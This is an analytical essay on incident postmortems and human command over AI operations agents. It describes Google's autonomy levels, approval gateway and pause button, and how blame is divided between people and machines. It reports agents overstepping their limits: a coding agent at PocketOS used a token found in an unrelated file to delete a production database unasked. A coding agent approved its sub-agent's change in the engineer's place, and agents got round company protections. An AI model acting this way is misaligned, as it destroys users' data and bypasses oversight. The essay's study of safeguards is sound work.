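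Google needs records of good investigations to grade an agent's work. One system uses human responders' chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct what they did and which hypotheses they considered. When an on-call engineer declares an incident mitigated, the software suggests which mitigations the engineer applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects each suggestion. Google calls the records that human experts have verified "Gold" data. It also uses software-generated labels, but it checks the better ones against the Gold data, because a score based on unreliable labels would misstate the agent's accuracy.

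Every night Google tests the agent on a changing set of recent incidents. Another language model, the "judge", grades the agent's reasoning, its path through the investigation and its tool calls against the human record. Ordinary code scores the final mitigation, and a vague recommendation to "rollback" counts as wrong because the agent has to name the exact program and version to roll back.

The paper shows two graded investigations. In one, the agent diagnosed and mitigated the problem correctly. In the other, it misidentified the root cause and failed to mitigate the incident. The judge then critiqued the agent's logic and filed a bug with a plan for improving the agent. This made the failed diagnosis an engineering task, and nobody had to describe it as an operator's mistake.

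Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures for how often the judge's critiques are right or how much the resulting bug reports have improved the agent. The human record can confirm that the agent was wrong, but it is a weaker check on the judge's explanation of why. In the earlier of the two posts, Pan argues that the system that produced an incident cannot reliably diagnose its own failures, so a human has to review the chain of causes. Google applies a similar principle to AI-written code by isolating the agent that writes the code from the agent that defines the tests, so that they don't share a bias. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not state whether AI Operator and its judge are separated in this way.

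The human labels may be wrong too. A tired engineer might accept a suggested label without much thought. An agent that found a different but equally good mitigation would also score lower.

### An invented incident, written up twice

The following incident and its numbers are invented. An online shop keeps jobs such as charging cards and sending receipts in a queue, and worker programs take jobs from it. At 14:00 the credential the workers use to log in to the database expires. Each worker holds its unfinished jobs in memory and keeps trying to log in. From outside, the workers appear to be running but idle, and no job finishes.

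The shop's operations agent can see the length of the queue, the state of the workers and the write-ups of earlier stalls. Several of those stalls were deadlocks, in which programs wait for one another and none can proceed. The agent cannot query the database's login records, which are filling with refused logins. At 14:06 it reports a deadlock and proposes restarting the workers. The on-call engineer, who can see the queue growing, approves. The restart wipes the workers' memory and destroys 4,000 jobs in progress. The new workers cannot log in either, and the stall continues until 14:31, when a database engineer reads the login records and renews the credential.

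A careful author with a conventional template might write this:

| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The workers' database credential expired at 14:00. |
| Contributing factors | Nobody had scheduled a renewal. A restart discards jobs that workers hold in memory. |
| Detection | An alert on the length of the queue at 14:04. |
| Action items | Renew credentials automatically. Make workers return unfinished jobs to the queue before a restart. Clarify the runbook for stalled queues. |

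The first two action items are good. Returning unfinished jobs to the queue would have saved all 4,000, whatever the agent believed, and people who regard the agent as a tool would recommend this kind of repair. Only the runbook item deserves Pan's criticism, since nothing in the incident suggests that the runbook was unclear. But none of the three changes the agent's diagnosis. If a network fault cuts the workers off from the database next month, the agent will see the same idle workers and may well propose the same restart.

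The extended template adds these findings:

| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| What the agent inferred | "Workers are deadlocked. A restart will clear the stall." |
| Correct inference | The workers could not log in to the database, so a restart could not help. |
| Missed signal | Refused logins, in records that the agent could not query. |
| Change that would have supplied it | Include recent refused logins in the queue-diagnostic tool's output. |
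| Kinds of failure | Tool and handoff. |
| Further action items | Change the diagnostic tool. Show the approver which relevant systems the agent could not see. Replay the saved inputs against a target failure rate. |

These items concern how the agent and the engineer reached their decision, so they could also prevent a bad restart when the cause isn't a credential. They add to the conventional list but would be a poor replacement for it.

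Reviewers need to examine the engineer's approval separately, since a person made that decision. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) reports research suggesting that people perform substantially better with a correct AI diagnosis, and significantly worse with an incorrect one, than with no AI. If the approval screen showed a confident diagnosis but didn't list the systems the agent hadn't seen, the engineer's approval was understandable. A reviewer who wrote "the engineer should have checked the database" would be returning to a first story, which blames the engineer without explaining the approval.

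Under Pan's definitions, the missing records could count as a tool failure, because the diagnostic tool left out the relevant part, or as a data failure, because the agent's information was incomplete, so the classification is less clear than it looks in the table. Either way, the agent is excused rather easily. An experienced engineer who could not see the database would probably have said so before proposing a restart, and the agent did not. Pan reserves "agent failure" for cases in which the model had the right context, so the scheme has no obvious category for an agent that fails to recognise what it doesn't know.

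Reviewers filling in the field for the missed signal are also prone to hindsight bias. Once they know about the credential, the login records look like the obvious place to search, though at 14:06 they were one source among perhaps hundreds. A team that adds the missed signal to the agent's inputs after every incident could cause the agent to overlook signals it already has. Papapanagiotou and colleagues limit the text that AI Operator handles at each step, because a model can lose track or invent things over a long investigation.

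### Why the repair stays open

An engineer can test whether a fix for an ordinary bug works. Google's disk-erasing software, for example, treated an empty list as "no filter", and once someone corrected that, running it with an empty list could show that it handled the case properly. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so a change to its tools or information alters how often it goes wrong. One correct answer after the change is therefore weak evidence that the team has solved the problem.

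Suppose that the shop's engineers replay the saved inputs 50 times and the agent infers a deadlock in 44 of the runs. They add the refused logins, replay the incident another 50 times, and the agent never infers a deadlock. This is an excellent result, and the change clearly helped. But the engineers still need to know what failure rate could remain. If the agent fails on each replay with probability *p*, and the replays are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

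(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n*.

After 50 replays without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 5.8%. If the true rate were that high or higher, 50 clean replays would happen by luck at most one time in twenty. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 clean replays, and a single failure in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

The formula assumes that the failure rate stays the same across runs and that each run is independent. If the engineers have turned off the model's randomness, or if the software reuses a stored answer, 50 replays may amount to one. The formula also assumes that whoever scores the replays recognises failures, and that the engineers chose the number of runs beforehand. If they keep adjusting the tool until they get 50 clean runs and report only those, the limit is too optimistic. Most importantly, the result applies only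 to this one incident. To estimate how the agent handles stalled queues in general, the engineers need to test it on stalls with many different causes, in roughly the proportions expected in production.

Pan recognises that an action item for an agent's error should commit the team to reducing the failure rate, not eliminating the error, but some of the suggested targets are too easy to meet. One item closes when the agent passes a set of tests that includes the incident. If the agent passes that case on a single attempt, the formula still allows a failure rate of up to 95%. Another item cuts the share of queue recoveries that the agent performs alone from 80% to 30%, with a review after fifty incidents. The agent would then have acted alone in about 15 of them, and 15 clean recoveries still allow a failure rate of up to about 18%. Reviewers would learn more if they also scored the agent's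 diagnoses in the other 35.

Pan's third suggestion is a guardrail, a fixed check that stops a dangerous action however confident the agent is. For example, a human might have to approve a recovery plan before it empties a database table. A team can test such a check like ordinary software and then close the action item. The check is also hard to distinguish from the confirmation prompt that Pan dismissed in the opening story, which might have stopped the wrong script if someone had read it properly.

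In Wu's case, an audit of 15 incidents found that the system's automated rules had prevented none of them, but that the rules in place afterwards blocked 87% from recurring. This suggests that fixed checks are useful against known failures but offer little protection against new ones.

### When the agent had the information it needed

Local rationality works for people partly because the reviewers are people too. Once they know what Zara saw, they can imagine themselves in her place and judge whether they would have suspected DockerHub. They probably can't do the same for a language model.

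Hochstein himself has become more doubtful. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), he discusses security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in which AI agents pursued their goals in ways no one would expect of a person. He writes that colleagues would call it unreasonable for a teammate to exploit unknown security flaws to get round the company's own protections and finish a task. He compares future agents to "alien minds" and expects more capable models to be harder to predict. He foresees an outage that agents make worse by repeatedly trying to repair it, and says he has "no idea" how people will respond afterwards to the agents' role.

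Reed, who manages incident operations at Chime, gives a smaller example in *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*. An engineer asked Claude, working as a coding agent, to add a translation to software and to check with the engineer before changing the phrase. Claude passed the job to a second agent, then approved that agent's work itself, in the engineer's place. The change caused an incident. Reed remarks that humans generally would not do this.

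Pan's fields are of little use here. The agent had the instruction and acknowledged it, so the reviewers have no missed signal to write down and no new information to supply. They can record an agent failure, add a test case and prevent the agent from approving changes. The last of these is again a restriction that the tool view would recommend.

The objection therefore limits the view but doesn't defeat it. Reviewers can use replays to find out which inputs lead the agent to a wrong diagnosis, without imagining what it is like to be the agent. The method is most useful when the agent lacked something it needed or received something misleading, as in the invented incident and Wu's four cases. When the agent had what it needed, replays can measure how often it goes wrong but may never reveal a reason that a person would recognise, and there may not be one. If only one replay in fifty goes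 wrong, the original error may have been an unlucky draw from the answers the model could have given, and an explanation of why it "made sense" would then be misleading.

### When the explanation is plausible but false

Reviewers may also believe a wrong explanation. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its answer, so reviewers who rely on it may fill in the "missed signal" field with a guess. Wu's assistant turned an error page into a believable news story, and a model that has to explain a failure from an incomplete trace could invent an explanation in much the same way. Wu's own postmortems may have this problem, since Claude helped write them. An approver can't count on an explanation during the incident either. Woods cites findings that AI explanations did not improve how well people and machines performed together.

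In the invented incident, the reviewers believe the agent inferred a deadlock because it could not see the refused logins. The write-ups of earlier deadlocks might have been the real reason, and the agent might then have recommended a restart even if it had seen the refusals. The engineers can test this by replaying the incident in four versions, with and without the refused logins and with and without the old write-ups. If the agent still infers a deadlock when it has the login records, and stops only when the write-ups are removed, then the "missed signal" entry is wrong and the planned change to the diagnostic tool will not help.

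Such a test shows which inputs change the outcome, so a team can choose a repair without knowing what happened inside the model. The team has to run the test soon, however, because Pan warns that vendors sometimes update a model without changing its name. A replay three months later may test a different model from the one that recommended the restart.

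## The view that blamelessness protects people and not agents

A team can describe an agent's mistake more bluntly than an engineer's, because the agent has no job to lose and cannot withhold its records. On this view, blamelessness protects people, so reviewers should name the agent's error plainly and keep protecting everyone who worked with it.

### What the protection is for

The argument starts from Allspaw and Google's reason for the norm, that engineers who fear punishment or shame hold back facts. Blamelessness is in effect a bargain in which engineers share information that only they have, and the company agrees not to punish them for it.

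Such a bargain doesn't apply to an agent. Nobody can demote it, and its trace contains the same entries however the postmortem treats it, so the team gains nothing by being lenient towards it. But the engineer who approved a restart knows whether she read the proposal first, and the engineer who set up the agent knows why he gave it such a broad role and who was pressing him to finish. The trace contains none of this, and both engineers could lose their jobs for admitting it.

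Allspaw and Google were writing about people, and neither draws this conclusion about agents. The argument is inferred from the reason they give for blamelessness. It fits the way Google writes about ordinary software, since in the workbook's account of the disk-erasing incident, Google names the bug and makes no excuses for the program.

Blameless reviewers withhold censure from an engineer and look for the conditions that made the engineer's action seem sensible. The disclosure argument removes only the reason for withholding censure when the action was an agent's, so reviewers still have to look for the conditions. In the invented queue incident, they can write that the agent misdiagnosed the stall and still ask which records it could not see.

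Google objects to dramatic phrases such as "careless ignorance" in a postmortem because they distract readers from the main message and make colleagues less willing to speak. An agent's willingness to speak is not a concern, but "the AI went haywire" still distracts readers. It is more useful to name the agent plainly and give the time, the command and the credential.

People can still lose something when reviewers find that an agent was wrong. An engineer who argued for adopting the agent, or who wrote all its instructions, may read "the agent made an elementary mistake" as a criticism of their own judgement and become slower to report its near misses. Reviewers who want that engineer's help need to describe the agent carefully, for the engineer's sake.

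Teams that train their own models have another reason to be careful. If they penalise runs in which the model's reasoning text admits a mistake, training may favour leaving out such admissions, which would make the text less informative. This seldom matters directly to teams that use a vendor's model.

### "The AI did it"

"The AI did it" can end an inquiry as early as "human error" once did, because either finding gives the team both a cause and a remedy. The team changes the model or the prompt and looks no further. Pan, on tianpan.co, compares a category called "AI failure" to writing "computer broke" in 1995. An earlier post on tianpan.co divides failures in multi-agent systems into three layers: a model may make a poor decision, the code that coordinates the agents may pass bad information between them, or the software that runs them may mishandle partial results. An engineer who reads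 only that "the AI" failed doesn't know which layer to repair.

"Blaming the computer" was an excuse before language models existed. Helen Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, as Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The other three were the number of people who contribute to any system, the acceptance of bugs, and the ownership of software without liability for it.

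A finding against the agent can also shield people who had more control over the outcome than the on-call engineer did, such as those who chose the vendor, set the deadline, or decided how much the agent could change. Suppose a manager in the invented shop had decided to put the agent into service before anyone had connected it to the login records. The finding "The agent misdiagnosed a deadlock" would be accurate but would omit that decision. Blamelessness protects both the manager and the engineer from punishment, but it doesn't give either of them a right to be left out of the timeline. The postmortem should record the manager's decision and the reasons for it.

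Stay SaaSy's blog post *Blameful Post-Mortems* proposes a much harsher remedy, in which every issue is somebody's fault. If the job was nobody's, the fault lies with the leader who left it unassigned. Teams are also answerable for their outside suppliers: "You picked the third party provider, you need to own their outcomes." Under this rule, nobody could avoid fault by blaming an agent. But the post also requires the fault to lie primarily with one person or team, because it holds that blaming several is the same as blaming none. Incidents with agents seldom fit that requirement, because a destructive action usually gets through only when several safeguards are missing, and different people were in charge of them. A person who expects to carry the whole fault also has a strong reason to say less. A team can keep the useful part of the rule by giving each decision about the agent an owner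 who must see that it is fixed, without first deciding who was at fault.

These are good reasons to think that a sentence naming the agent's error is incomplete, but they don't justify leaving it out. The postmortem should include both that sentence and the tool view's questions about permissions.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a highly automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

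One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without that reading, the flight computer gave control to the pilots and turned off its usual protection against a stall, in which an aircraft flies too slowly and too steeply to stay up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but one of the junior pilots raised it.

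The design of the cockpit made this mistake hard to notice. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through his own control stick, and for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose had risen to an extreme angle, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

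French investigators named a combination of causes, including the crew's training and the way the system gave feedback. American news outlets led with the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem with the tubes and had begun replacing them on this model, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish traces the imbalance to regulation as well as the press. Under the American standard, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. No certificate covers the interaction between pilot and autopilot. If the handover fails after the autopilot has given the required time, the software has by definition worked correctly, and only the pilot can have failed.

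An approval step can put an engineer in the same position. If the agent proposes changes and an engineer approves them, every harmful change formally counts as a bad approval, even if the engineer had little time or information to judge it. Amazon's finding of "user error" in the Kiro dispute can be questioned on the same grounds.

Elish considers it reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer. But she objects that "human error" generally means the operator's error and not the designer's. Her objection gives reviewers a strong reason to state what the agent did. If they omit its error because they think blamelessness covers agents too, the engineer's approval may be the only decision left in the timeline, which could lead readers to blame the engineer.

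Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a computerised radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and a *New York Times* headline attributed the error to a "Computer Mistake". Elish points to several differences from the air crash: investigators had spent months on the causes before the accidents became public, the technician could not see the malfunction, and the machine had failed to perform as designed. Reviewers of an agent's error can investigate as patiently, but they will seldom find such a clear departure from the design, because the designers left the choice of steps to the agent.

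### How people divide blame with a machine

Elish's evidence consists of a few famous accidents, chosen to illustrate the idea. Experiments can test whether people blame a machine less when a human is beside it. Awad and colleagues did this for cars in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), the preprint of a study published in a journal in 2020. Participants read about crashes in which a primary driver drove the car and a secondary driver could intervene. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In a "bad intervention", the secondary driver wrongly overrode the primary driver, and in a "missed intervention", the secondary driver failed to correct the primary driver's mistake.

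In the second study, a machine that drove a fully autonomous car received an average blame rating of 75.56. Its rating was significantly lower whenever it shared control with a person. Perceived competence didn't explain how participants judged missed interventions. They rated humans and machines as equally competent, whether asked before or after reading about the accident.

Participants also gave some blame to people and machines that had no part in the decision. Even passengers in fully autonomous cars received a little. The researchers suggest that people may see these passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting in.

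The missed intervention is the most relevant case for an engineering team because it resembles an engineer approving an agent's bad proposal. If managers judge as these participants did, they will blame an agent less for the same mistake when a person has approved it. Something similar seems to have happened after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Elish quotes the local police chief, who said soon afterwards that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Two months later, a preliminary federal report described how the software had misclassified the pedestrian and automatic braking that might have stopped the car was off in autonomous mode. The report also cited the driver's failure to brake in time.

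Studies in which participants read a short story and rate the characters are good at isolating one factor, but their conditions differ greatly from those of a postmortem meeting. The participants judged strangers from a summary that settled the facts, and their ratings had no consequences. Engineers judge colleagues they will work with the next day, they can open the logs, and many have learned to avoid assigning blame. A secondary driver also watches the road continuously, whereas an approver may see one proposal on a screen. The direction of the effect could well be the same among executives, journalists and customers, who also learn of an incident from a short account. It is less likely to be the same among engineers who review the trace, and the studies are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in either group.

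A blame rating also doesn't measure what the blamed person would withhold, and the disclosure argument depends on that. A more direct experiment would give engineers a draft postmortem of an incident they had worked on, vary how bluntly it named the agent's error, and count the relevant facts that the approver volunteered.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it encountered a mismatch in the login credentials. Nobody had asked it to respond to an incident.

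The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an access token, which works as a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent one deletion request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send it commands. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the database and the backups.

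At first, the most recent copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He also published an account of the incident on X, where it got more than 6.8 million views within days.

Crane announced that the agent had "confessed in writing" and printed a statement in which it listed the rules it had broken. Futurism noted that his account relied heavily on this self-diagnosis, whose value as evidence is a separate problem. But Crane also dismissed "AI deleted some data" as the surface story and called the event "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure".

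He criticized Cursor because its advertised guardrails against destructive actions had failed, along with PocketOS's own written rules. Anticipating the objection that he should have used a better model, he wrote that he had used the best one on sale. He thought Railway's failures were arguably worse. Its API deleted a production volume without requiring confirmation, its tokens allowed far more than their purpose required, and it kept backups in the same volume as the data. He left the model's own responsibility for a later article. His only comment about his own company was that it would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

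Railway replied the following Tuesday with a blog post by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab wrote that a person running a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, "and that interpretation can drift". Railway's API had treated the agent's request like one from any script. But Abdelwahab also conceded that the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to choose, and disclosed that customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway had since added the same delay to the API. Tom's Hardware read the post as an apparent admission of some culpability.

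In a statement to ABC News, reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, instead described a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions and had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. By saying "customer" and "granted", Cooper presented the agent as PocketOS's responsibility. The report mentions requests for comment to Cursor and Anthropic but contains no statement from either.

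The two companies also disagreed about facts. Crane wrote that nobody could restrict a Railway token. Abdelwahab listed several scopes, from a whole account down to one environment of one project, and said that this token had the broadest. Both may be partly right, since the list includes no simple token that can only change domains. Crane believed that the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab said that the deletion had only made them look unavailable and that Railway also kept backups at another site. By Sunday, Crane reported that Railway had restored the data, and he praised Cooper for acting within 30 minutes of finding out. His first post had complained that Cooper had not responded publicly, although it also quoted a reply from him. Crane wrote that post during an emergency, so it should not be used to settle who was at fault.

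Most of the early comments on the forum Hacker News blamed Crane. One commenter put the blame "entirely on the author" for running agents without checking how Railway worked, and another had read Crane's account to the end looking for any admission of responsibility. A minority took a view closer to that of a blameless reviewer. They said that customers have to trust their vendors at some point, and that storing a token with excessive permissions was bad practice but an understandable mistake.

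The most useful part of the thread was about fixes. Several commenters doubted that a confirmation step would have helped, because an agent trying to delete a volume would just confirm. They wanted narrower permissions instead. Crane had partly anticipated this objection by asking for a confirmation that an agent could not complete, such as one sent to a person's phone. One commenter had built an API that responds to a dangerous request with a random code and a list of what would be deleted. It makes the change only if a second request includes the code, so the person or agent making the request is at least shown the consequences first.

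Much of the argument was over whether PocketOS had given the agent access to production. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports that critics accused PocketOS of allowing the agent too much access, to which Crane replied: "Didn't give it access, it found it." The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributed the loss in part to "a decision" to give an agent access to production. If Crane is right, nobody made that decision, but somebody did leave a powerful credential where the agent could read it. A blameless reviewer would ask why that had seemed safe. According to Crane's post, PocketOS thought the token could only manage domains, and he told ABC News, "I thought we were protected."

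Crane is only partly a moral crumple zone. He did not order the deletion or know what the token could do, and thousands of strangers could judge him before Railway had explained its side. Elish expects operators to take the blame during that period. But Crane was also the founder, responsible for choosing both vendors and for not having a recent backup elsewhere. In a larger company, an engineer would have supervised the agent and an executive would have made those choices, and the engineer would have been much easier to find. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, records roles rather than fault. It lists PocketOS as both a deployer of the system and a party harmed by it.

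A postmortem could name the agent's error here: "A coding agent working in staging used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume that production depended on. Nobody had asked it to delete anything." It would then list the contributing factors, including the token's scope, the API's lack of a delay and the absence of a recent backup outside Railway. It wouldn't need to name the person who stored the token. This approach also leads to repairs at both companies, which blaming only the agent or only Crane would not. The 48-hour delay now protects all of Railway's customers, including those whose own engineers delete the wrong volume.

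No such joint postmortem has appeared, and it would have been hard to arrange. Blamelessness works inside a company because the managers who ask for candour also control the punishments. PocketOS could promise its own staff that they had nothing to fear, but it could not credibly promise the same to Railway or Anysphere. Crane had also told millions of readers that he was talking to lawyers. Railway still published a fairly frank account, though it had already recovered the data by then.

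## Who holds command when an agent can change production

Nobody was directing a response when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database, because the deletion started the incident. When a team lets an agent into an incident already under way, the agent may make changes faster than the incident commander can read about them, yet incident command depends on one person knowing about every change. In Google's fictional outage, Malcolm could do no harm until a colleague phoned him, but an agent that already has access to production could do harm as soon as the alert fires.

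An agent may advise a human commander, respond first and page a human when it gets stuck, or coordinate the response itself. These arrangements differ mainly in who is allowed to start, stop or reverse a change.

| Arrangement | Who starts a change | Who stops it | Who reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | A human responder, or the agent once a human approves | The commander | A human, or the agent with a second approval |
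| The agent responds first | The agent, within limits that people set beforehand | The agent, software that checks its actions, or an engineer with an off switch | The agent until a human takes command, then that human |
| The agent coordinates | The agent, which may also assign the work to people or other agents | The agent, or a human who overrides it | The agent, unless a human has taken over |

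### Agents that advise

Krafton, the South Korean maker of PUBG: Battlegrounds, uses its AI agents only to advise. According to TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Krafton engineer Junghun Kim told a conference in June 2026 that AI can still misjudge an incident, so letting it take critical actions that are hard to roll back is too risky. Krafton's coding agents help responders search several sources for a cause, and they draft postmortems and on-call handover notes. The company had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in roughly the first five months of 2026, and its average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Kim credits the response platform Krafton built, "not some sort of AI magic".

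Salesforce gives its agents a larger role. Donoghue, who runs incident response there, describes a set of agents called the Incident Command Deputy in *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time*. The agents collect evidence, form hypotheses, run light checks and recommend actions to the commander and the owners of the affected services, who can start a repair with one click. Donoghue claims that automated prioritisation and repair cut response time for the most common major incidents by about 70 to 80%. She doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how she compared response times, and Salesforce sells Agentforce, the product on which the agents are built.

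The Salesforce system also ranks which customers to restore first, based on their contracts, the revenue at stake and how far the damage has spread. Donoghue sees eliminating "manual debate" as a benefit. But deciding who waits is a large part of a commander's job, and a commander who always follows the ranking has handed that decision to the system, even though a human still clicks the button.

AWS first let its DevOps Agent make changes on 25 August 2026, and a human has to approve each one. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026) describes tests of this feature on two staged network faults. The agent's role permitted almost everything except managing identities and credentials, but AWS treats the role as an upper limit and issues temporary credentials for each approved change that cover only that operation. In the first test, the agent tried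 to restore a missing firewall rule, but AWS blocked it because the operation was not on its list of supported actions. In the second, Takayama approved a new network route, and the agent added it and restored the connection.

AWS's agent also refuses some operations even after a human approves them, including deleting servers, database tables and storage. A rule like this would have stopped Kiro's reported deletion of the Cost Explorer environment. AWS promises that the agent's mitigation plans include steps to check whether a change worked and to undo it if needed.

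Microsoft sets fewer limits on what its agent can do. According to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*, the Azure SRE Agent can run anything a person can run in Azure's command-line tool. A team can require human approval for each change to Azure infrastructure (Review mode) or let the agent act and then report (Autonomous mode). Microsoft's *Run modes* recommends Review for production incidents and advises teams to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar cases alone.

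The same page gives Autonomous as the default for a new incident response plan. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that by default the agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Perhaps the default has changed since, or the announcement referred to the agent-wide setting, which still starts in Review but applies only where a plan has no setting of its own. Either way, a team that accepts the plan's default has made the agent a first responder, possibly without meaning to.

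In review mode, only people with the product's administrator role can approve a change, and the incident commander may not be one of them. An administrator who approves a change without telling the commander is doing what Google calls freelancing, even if they read the proposal carefully. The simplest remedy is to give the operations lead approval rights and have everyone else send proposals to that person.

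### When the commander doesn't know

A responder can also bring AI into an incident without mentioning it. In one account Reed collected from practitioners, a company ran two versions of the same service, one in Java and one in Go. The Go version did not handle a rare case and left some data untagged. Its author had left long before, and the responders knew little Go, so they asked an AI tool to translate the relevant Java code. They forgot to ask for tests and struggled to review the resulting Go code. They deployed it, and it caused a second incident that took days to clean up.

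Reed estimates that the AI-written code made the original incident two to three times longer. He calls this his own commentary and says he cannot prove it, because nobody knows how long the repair would have taken without it. Responders who couldn't write Go might not have done better by hand.

Because of that case, Reed asks responders who use AI during an incident to tell the commander what they are using it for. He is sure that a commander who had known would have called in more help, probably including someone who could write Go. Disclosure would have helped mainly by exposing the missing skill. Reed also wants AI systems to identify themselves in the incident channel, so that a commander knows whether a claim comes from a colleague or a program.

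Reed also cites a study of nurses in which participants did 53 to 67% better with AI predictions than without when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Reed interprets the results as showing that people coped better with misleading AI when it gave only an explanation, without a recommendation. Nursing is very different from repairing software, but if the result carries over, presenting an agent's findings with a one-click repair button is riskier than presenting them as a plain list of evidence.

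### Google's levels, gateway and Red Button

Google has published the most detailed scheme for moving an agent from giving advice to taking action. In it, Papapanagiotou and colleagues define five levels of autonomy according to who does each part of the work.

| Level | Who investigates | Who approves | Who makes the change | Who handles problems that take several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Human | Human | Human | Human |
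| L1, assisted | Agent | Human | Human | Human |
| L2, partial autonomy | Agent | Human | Agent | Human |
| L3, high autonomy | Agent | Agent, in well-defined scenarios | Agent | Human |
| L4, full autonomy | Agent | Agent | Agent | Agent |

At L4, the agent plans a series of actions, watches their effects, tries something else or rolls back if they fail, and manages the incident until the system is stable. Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical one because the agent then makes changes without a human looking at them first. An agent reaches L3 only for bounded scenarios, and only after a sustained record of success on incidents that human experts have checked.

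AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An incident goes through these steps:

1. An alert fires, and AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel. The on-call engineer can read its reasoning text, comment on it and direct the agent's attention elsewhere.
2. AI Operator chooses a mitigation and sends it to a gateway, which Google calls Actus or the Actuation Agent. The gateway offers only a filtered list of tools and turns the request into an exact plan.
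3. The gateway does a dry run, which predicts the effects without changing anything. It also checks that the plan addresses an open incident and looks for other changes in progress.
4. A human approves or rejects the plan if the operation is critical. In a minor incident the agent may go ahead, but if the gateway detects elevated risk or an unusual state in production, it downgrades the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer.
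5. The gateway makes the change and monitors whether it worked. If the alert clears within a set period, AI Operator stops. Otherwise it investigates again and forms a new plan.
6. If AI Operator cannot find the cause, or the problem is outside its limits, it escalates to a human and posts the history of its investigation.

The downgrade is the best idea in the scheme, because an action's risk depends on when it is taken. Google's example is diverting traffic from a group of machines, which may be harmless on a quiet night and dangerous when the region is at its busiest. A permission fixed in advance can't adjust to those conditions. The gateway also applies its capacity checks and rate limits to both agents and people, as those who see the agent as a tool would recommend.

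Google's engineers can overrule all of this with a "Red Button" that lets them pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or withdraw L3 permission across all of Google's systems. The last option is the mildest, since agents could presumably still investigate and propose changes for a human to approve.

Pausing an agent doesn't reverse what it has already done. If it has moved half of a service's traffic when someone presses the button, an engineer still has to decide whether to finish the move or undo it. The button could also stop an agent that is successfully repairing something else, so whoever presses it should tell the commanders of any other incidents.

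AI Operator's response to a failed mitigation fits the levels poorly. It investigates again and forms a new strategy, and Google lists trying alternatives after a failure among the marks of L4. At L2 a human sees each new attempt, but in a minor incident at L3 the agent might make several before anyone looks. Google requires rate limits and automatic cut-offs for agents in general, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how many failed repairs AI Operator may make before it must stop.

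### The case for putting agents first

Software engineer Boris Tane thinks most teams are too cautious (*On-Call Is Now Theatre*, 2026). Teams set their alert thresholds high because each alert may wake someone. They therefore ignore weak signals, such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times, until the problem is large enough to page for. An agent can investigate every such signal. Tane also argues that coding agents now change production so often that a team's speed depends on how fast its people can work out what broke.

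Tane would therefore have agents triage every alert. An agent would close false alarms, attaching its reasoning, and investigate several hypotheses about the real ones. It would repair what it could and page an engineer only for something new, with the evidence already assembled. Tane is building a company on this idea, and his essay includes no figures from incidents.

It is less clear how much Tane would let agents do without approval. He wants software that "fixes what it can", but he also insists that an investigation should end in a pull request, a proposed code change that a person reviews, and tells engineers that their job is "to say yes or no". AWS describes a design with this kind of review, in which its Kiro agent writes the fix, a developer approves it, and the usual deployment software puts it into production. An agent that responds first is much less risky if it waits for approval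 before acting.

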